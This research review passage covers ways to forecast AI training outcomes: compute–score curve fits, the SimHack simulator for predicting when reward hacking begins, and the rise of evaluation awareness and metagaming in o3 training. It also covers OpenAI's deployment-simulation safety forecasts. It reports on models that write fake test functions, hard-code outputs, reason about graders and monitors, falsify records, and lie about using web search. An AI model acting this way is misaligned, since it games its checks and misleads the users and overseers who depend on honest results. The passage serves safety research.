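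R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated to 100,000. For a larger model, it was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. In both cases the later scores followed the curve closely. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 for the ceiling, on a scale from 0 to 1.

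Extrapolating to two or three times the compute is a short step compared with OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, and the curve flattens. With made-up values of R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 2 and C_mid = 10,000, the score is 0.58 at 40,000 GPU-hours and only 0.595 at 80,000, so a prediction of no change would be nearly right. The curves are more useful for choosing between training methods, because some methods that look better early in training have lower ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error.

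These scores came from held-out problems in the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also fitted the same S-shaped curve to scores on other benchmarks, using 200 training steps to predict scores up to step 350. Its predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. A formula with no ceiling fitted the later scores better when the model trained only on mathematics, while the S-shaped curve fitted better when the training also included code. A forecaster would have had to choose between the two before seeing the later scores.

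### When will a model start to cheat?

A rising reward may also mean that the model has learned to exploit the scoring. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict, before a training run begins, when such reward hacking will set in, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. In one of the paper's coding environments, the prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will check the solution, but doesn't include the function's code, so the model can write its own version that approves any solution.

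Models that cheated more at the start sometimes did not reach the onset sooner, contrary to the obvious forecast. In another environment, the model could pass by satisfying only the example tests in the prompt. Most early answers that did so were simply incorrect programs. Answers that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at first but came to dominate.

Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each prompt. At every step it samples answers from these probabilities and then updates how far RL has moved each behaviour's log-odds from their starting value. Leaving out a smoothing term,

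new shift = old shift + learning rate × (a × old shift + b)

Here a and b depend on which answers the model has just sampled, both on this prompt and on others. When a is zero and b is constant, we get the idealised case in which every update multiplies the odds by the same factor. Deng and colleagues estimated these effects from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for eight new setups with a 4-billion-parameter model.

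| Method | Typical error in the onset | Rank correlation across setups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator did better than five real runs because the onset varies so much between seeds that a few runs estimate it poorly. Deng and colleagues also used it to choose four orderings of the training problems, then trained with them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, but one of the ordinary orderings put the problems most prone to hacking early, which may have exaggerated the difference. Starting with easy problems made hacking start earlier, as did sampling more answers per prompt.

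This does forecast an unwanted behaviour across model sizes and training setups. But it requires reference runs on the same problems and a detector for the hack, so it can't predict the exploitation of a loophole that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't predict what else a model will do once it has learned to cheat. Deng and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which connects reward hacking in RL with the broad misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code.

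In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that it ran some of that study's tests on a model from the training of o3, one of its reasoning models, and found no misaligned behaviour. However, successful reward hacking had remained very rare in that run, so the result is little evidence about whether hacking spreads once a model has learned it.

### A side effect found afterwards

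OpenAI's run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, had another unintended effect. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late checkpoint from the run on tests of whether a model acts covertly against its instructions. The share of answers in which the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

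Neither account describes a forecast of this rise. OpenAI says it noticed the increase while looking for the origin of such remarks in the finished o3. Two checkpoints also give little basis for extrapolation. If training continued for as long again, the rate would reach 39% if it kept rising in a straight line, but 77% if the odds grew by the same factor again.

OpenAI then looked at a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored from outside the scenario. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. In one environment it rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning wasn't the cause. A plausible explanation is that thinking about the grader helps a model earn rewards on many tasks.

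Another OpenAI post tests this more directly. Researchers trained two copies of each of several o3 checkpoints. One copy trained on documents in which the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority prefers the opposite, and the other copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The grader's influence is the difference in how often the two copies used the style, so rates of 70% and 30% would give 40 percentage points. This difference grew over RL training.

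Apollo Research warned in 2025 that future models might be much more aware of being evaluated. That general forecast has held so far, as OpenAI reports similar increases in newer runs. Removing training examples that mention evaluation may not prevent this rise. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says his team filtered such examples out of the first stage of its anti-scheming training, and awareness still rose.

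How reasoning about being evaluated affects behaviour is harder to predict. In Apollo's experiments with o3, it made covert actions less likely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, citing a study of open-weight models in which such reasoning had little effect. Later training can also make this reasoning harder to detect. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers at the end of the capabilities run to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had better motives or just stopped writing these thoughts down.

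### Sampling the finished model

A developer can avoid many of these problems by sampling the model after training, before release. OpenAI announced one such method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour.

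In tests on GPT-5-series models, the simulation predicted whether the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would rise or fall after release. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right in 92% of cases where the rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for standard tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all categories with changes that large, including those the standard tests don't measure, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

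The researchers fixed only their GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the real rates, and even these used a version of the method updated after the model's release. They had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not overall, partly because many rates hardly changed. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8.

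The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model secretly uses its browser as a calculator and tells the user it has searched the web (The Decoder, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behave, which better engineering might fix.

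Using real conversations also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. According to The Decoder, when researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of standard safety tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was similarly low.

Unlike SimHack, this method needs no theory of training and no reference runs, and an audit of the replies can turn up misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for. But it can't help a developer choose a training setup until the model exists. It also gives only limited warning of behaviour that occurs once in millions of conversations, or that develops over many steps of tool use.
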